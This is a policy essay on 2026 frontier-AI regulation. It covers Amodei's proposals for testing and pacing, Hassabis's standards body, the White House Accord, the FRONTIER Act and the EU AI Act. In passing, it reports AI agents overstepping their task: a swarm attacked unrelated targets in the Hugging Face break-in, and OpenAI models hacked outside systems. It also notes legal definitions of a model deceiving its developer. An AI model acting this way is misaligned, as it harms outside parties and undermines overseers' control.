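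Amodei accepts most of the premises but not the conclusion. In November 2026 he still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", in an essay that called for slower development. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* makes the same point about his June essay, which treats AI as a strategic weapon. He reconciles this position with his call for slower development by combining domestic regulation with export controls on chips and better protection against theft.

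Suppose American developers are six months ahead of China's and work at three-quarters of their usual speed for a year. They would make nine months of progress while Chinese developers made 12, so the lead would shrink to three months. If export controls also held Chinese developers to three-quarters speed, the lead would stay at six months. American developers could therefore slow down and stay ahead if their lead is large or the controls work. If neither is true, the argument for racing China is much stronger.

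If Chinese developers get much of their progress by stealing or imitating American models, American companies that speed up their own work also speed up China's. The case for racing China to AGI also depends on China wanting to get there first. Alibaba's chief executive talks as if it does, but China's government has put more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy. An American race to AGI could still persuade the government to change its priorities.

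### Two proposals for testing models

By the summer of 2026 the companies were proposing specific rules. On 10 June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) called for binding regulation of frontier models. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones. He thought the evidence of risk had become undeniable once Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how dangerous a frontier model could be to cybersecurity.

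Amodei's example was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. For models trained with more than a set amount of computation, Amodei proposed that:

- A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
- The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.
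- Either a government agency or private evaluators authorised by the government would do the testing.
- Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

He thought stricter measures might be necessary fairly soon if the most powerful models came to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, gives the details. The rules would apply to a developer that used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

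Anthropic was less definite about the power to block a model, and offered governments several options. One would require an agency to go to court before it could impose any restrictions. Another would let the agency act only after specific violations, such as failing to file a report or giving an evaluator too little access. These limits would make it harder for a government to punish a company for political reasons. Because lawsuits take time, Anthropic also suggested temporary orders for imminent dangers.

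OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says that the outside evaluator in OpenAI's version could not block a release, and that most of what would make OpenAI's system work doesn't exist yet. The two companies agreed that outsiders should examine their models, but differed over whether a bad result should be able to block a release.

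Hassabis followed in July with his standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Hassabis would introduce the new system in stages:

1. The body would choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above its thresholds would count as a frontier model, whichever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public.
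2. Developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. With federal agencies and national laboratories, the body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.
4. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers.

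Such a body could probably pay engineers more than a government agency can, and Hassabis wants it to update its tests about every three months. The voluntary stage is the weak part because "up to 30 days" could mean two days. The stage also has no end date, so a developer that disliked the mandatory tests would have a reason to keep arguing that the tests were not yet reliable.

Testing before release would also have missed the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model that did most of it. Anthropic's framework does somewhat better, because its risk reports would cover unreleased models that were substantially riskier than those on sale.

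### Would the rules favour the companies that proposed them?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. A regulator may depend on that industry for money and information, and its staff may hope to work there one day. Large companies may even welcome expensive rules, because smaller competitors are less able to afford them. If testing costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million.

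Both proposals deal with the cost to small firms by exempting them. Anthropic's thresholds leave out nearly every start-up, and Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier. A new company would face the rules only once it became a serious competitor, and by then it could probably afford to comply.

Keeping the evaluators independent is harder. If developers can choose among five qualified evaluators and one is lenient, every developer has a reason to choose that one. If an agency assigns evaluators at random, the lenient one examines only about a fifth of the developers. Anthropic calls the problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests random assignment, public ratings of evaluators and a common industry fund to pay them. Hassabis would put independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board of his proposed standards body, but most of its money would still come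 from industry.

The companies' expertise may matter more than their money. The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing knew far more about the aircraft. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 then killed 346 people. An AI regulator would start out even more dependent on the companies, since nobody else has trained a frontier model. Hassabis acknowledges this dependence when he says the first tests would come from consultation with developers, and that the body should eventually write its own secret tests.

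Companies could also benefit from a weak federal law if it cancelled stronger state laws. Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and only on the subjects the federal law covers. A company that mainly wanted to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for that.

### The call to pace the frontier

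On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had considered a slowdown pointless in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared what a more capable swarm with the same flaws could do.

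Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to make models safer. His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.
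2. **Democratic coordination:** developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and it committed to that step immediately. The second step needs government help because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

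The essay drew an unusually friendly response from rival companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Musk both reacted favourably and that Hassabis gave the idea qualified support. Agreeing was easy for Hassabis and Altman because both had already published plans that allowed for slower development, and it did not commit any of the three to a date or a limit.

President Trump opposed new rules. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, replied that companies could slow down without them. A company could do so alone, though it would risk losing customers to its rivals. Slowing down together, as Amodei's second step requires, would be much harder without new rules because competition law discourages such coordination.

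Karpf, who studies political communication, objected from the other side. He agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely and that regulation can change a technology's direction. But he questioned why Amodei should have so much say over the pace when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown could help the leader keep its position. This is a strong objection to any agreement in which the companies choose their own limits. It is a weaker objection to limits set by a government, or to embedded evaluators, who also constrain the leader.

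Sacks thought regulation was unnecessary because companies can restrain themselves, but Karpf did not want the public to depend on that restraint.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should oversee everyone and make sure the company fixes any problems.

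The accord, like Amodei's first step, brings in outsiders. But an auditor who visits occasionally sees less than an evaluator who works in the building, and the accord doesn't ask anyone to slow down. It is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the industry accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the same event, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

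Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Companies had done much to popularise "super intelligence", but OpenAI and Meta use it in their plans to mean AI far beyond today's. The order applies it to all AI, so in official usage the term does not distinguish those future systems from current ones.

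### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November sequel turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists the five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
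- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement. One method would be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training and internal use is the biggest change from June, when Amodei wanted to block only releases. That power would cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in. He also answered much of Karpf's objection by writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because a single company that defected could endanger the public.

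The waiting period would be fairly easy to enforce, since an inspector could check dates and computer records. Limiting the pace of the whole industry would be much harder, because it would require a way to measure that pace. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the method, so a company could exceed the limit by one method and be well within it by another.

### Attention, positions and enacted rules

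The White House and the heads of rival companies replied to Amodei's essay within days, a response few policy papers get.

Some positions have changed too. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but by mid-September 2026 it supported a federal bill that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic moved from supporting disclosure to supporting a government veto over its own models. In November a spokesperson for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said AI would be a top priority for the party's new majority.

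Very little of this has become law. The table lists the main American measures that resemble company proposals.

| Measure | Date | What it shares with company proposals or practice | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Similar requirements | Law |
| Trump's order on advanced AI | June 2026 | A somewhat larger role for government, according to Amodei | Executive order |
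| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Safety frameworks, licensed outside verifiers | Draft |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | The same, with stricter duties for larger developers | Bill, not passed |
| Incident hotline with China | September 2026 | International cooperation on safety | Announced by the White House |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Outside evaluators | Voluntary |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal bill. It had five original cosponsors, from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill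 that this Congress does not pass will lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

The Great American AI Act and Anthropic's text both treat it as a serious incident if a model deceives its developer "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit" such behaviour. This wording comes from SB 53, which California had passed the year before, so it isn't evidence that the bill copied Anthropic. The bill can't have copied Amodei's June essay either, because Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the draft six days before the essay appeared.

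The companies' influence on these bills is older and less direct. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon did the same. California then made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the transparency rules in the federal draft are similar to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes another provision that would have a federal centre license independent organisations to verify developers' safety. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a similar scheme with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in 2019.

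A company's voluntary practice can influence a law more than an essay does, because legislators can point to it as proof that the rule is workable. It also tends to produce mild laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding bills failed.

Two provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could still benefit the companies. First, a large developer would hire and pay the auditor who checks whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial stake in the other, but the developer could still look for a lenient auditor. Second, the bill's stricter tiers apply only to companies with revenue. A laboratory that spent billions on research but had no revenue would avoid them, whereas Anthropic's proposal would cover it.

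The bill's test of acceptable risk is more troubling. Safeguards would be good enough if a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, given the size and probability of each. A 1% chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion has an expected cost of $10 billion, so a developer that could credibly predict $20 billion of benefits would pass. Companies whose AGI plans promise cures for most diseases could use those promises to justify a great deal of danger under the bill.

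### What else could explain the change?

The security incidents of summer 2026 probably did more than any essay to produce the White House accord. The accord tells companies to make sure their models do not hack systems unintentionally, and Mascellino connects this wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The Hugging Face break-in was also one of Amodei's two reasons for writing his essay, so it and the accord partly had the same cause. But the incidents cannot explain the basic design of the federal bills, because the Great American AI Act was already public in early June.

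Insiders had also warned of danger. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and warned in a public letter that the world was "in peril". On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing when they come from someone who has just left a company or someone its executives ignored.

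The midterm elections best explain Congress's new interest in AI. Democrats won both chambers, and Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that voters had signaled they were "unhappy about AI". Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before Amodei called for a slower pace, so Democrats had reasons to act regardless of him. His five principles appeared after the election, when the new majority was looking for ideas, and could still affect what it proposes.

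Whether any proposal becomes law depends heavily on Trump. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, expects him to veto anything Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Parthasarathy is more hopeful that Republicans will work with Democrats.

The hotline with China is the weakest evidence of Amodei's influence, although he welcomed it. The White House announced it around the time of a state visit, in the same month as his first essay on pacing, and governments usually negotiate such agreements well in advance.

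### Europe acted first

The European Union passed binding rules for frontier models without waiting for the companies to request them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added duties for the most capable general-purpose models after chatbots became popular. Since August 2025, developers have had to evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine them a year later, and in serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market. In June 2026, Amodei asked the US government to take roughly the same power.

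The companies had more influence over how developers comply with regulation. Many of them contributed to the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, which calls for safety frameworks much like those the companies had already published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

Governments can also influence companies. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Anthropic proposed the same threshold to the United States two years after it became EU law. But the AI Act doesn't limit how fast AI research can proceed, so Amodei is asking for more than the EU has done by calling for such a limit.
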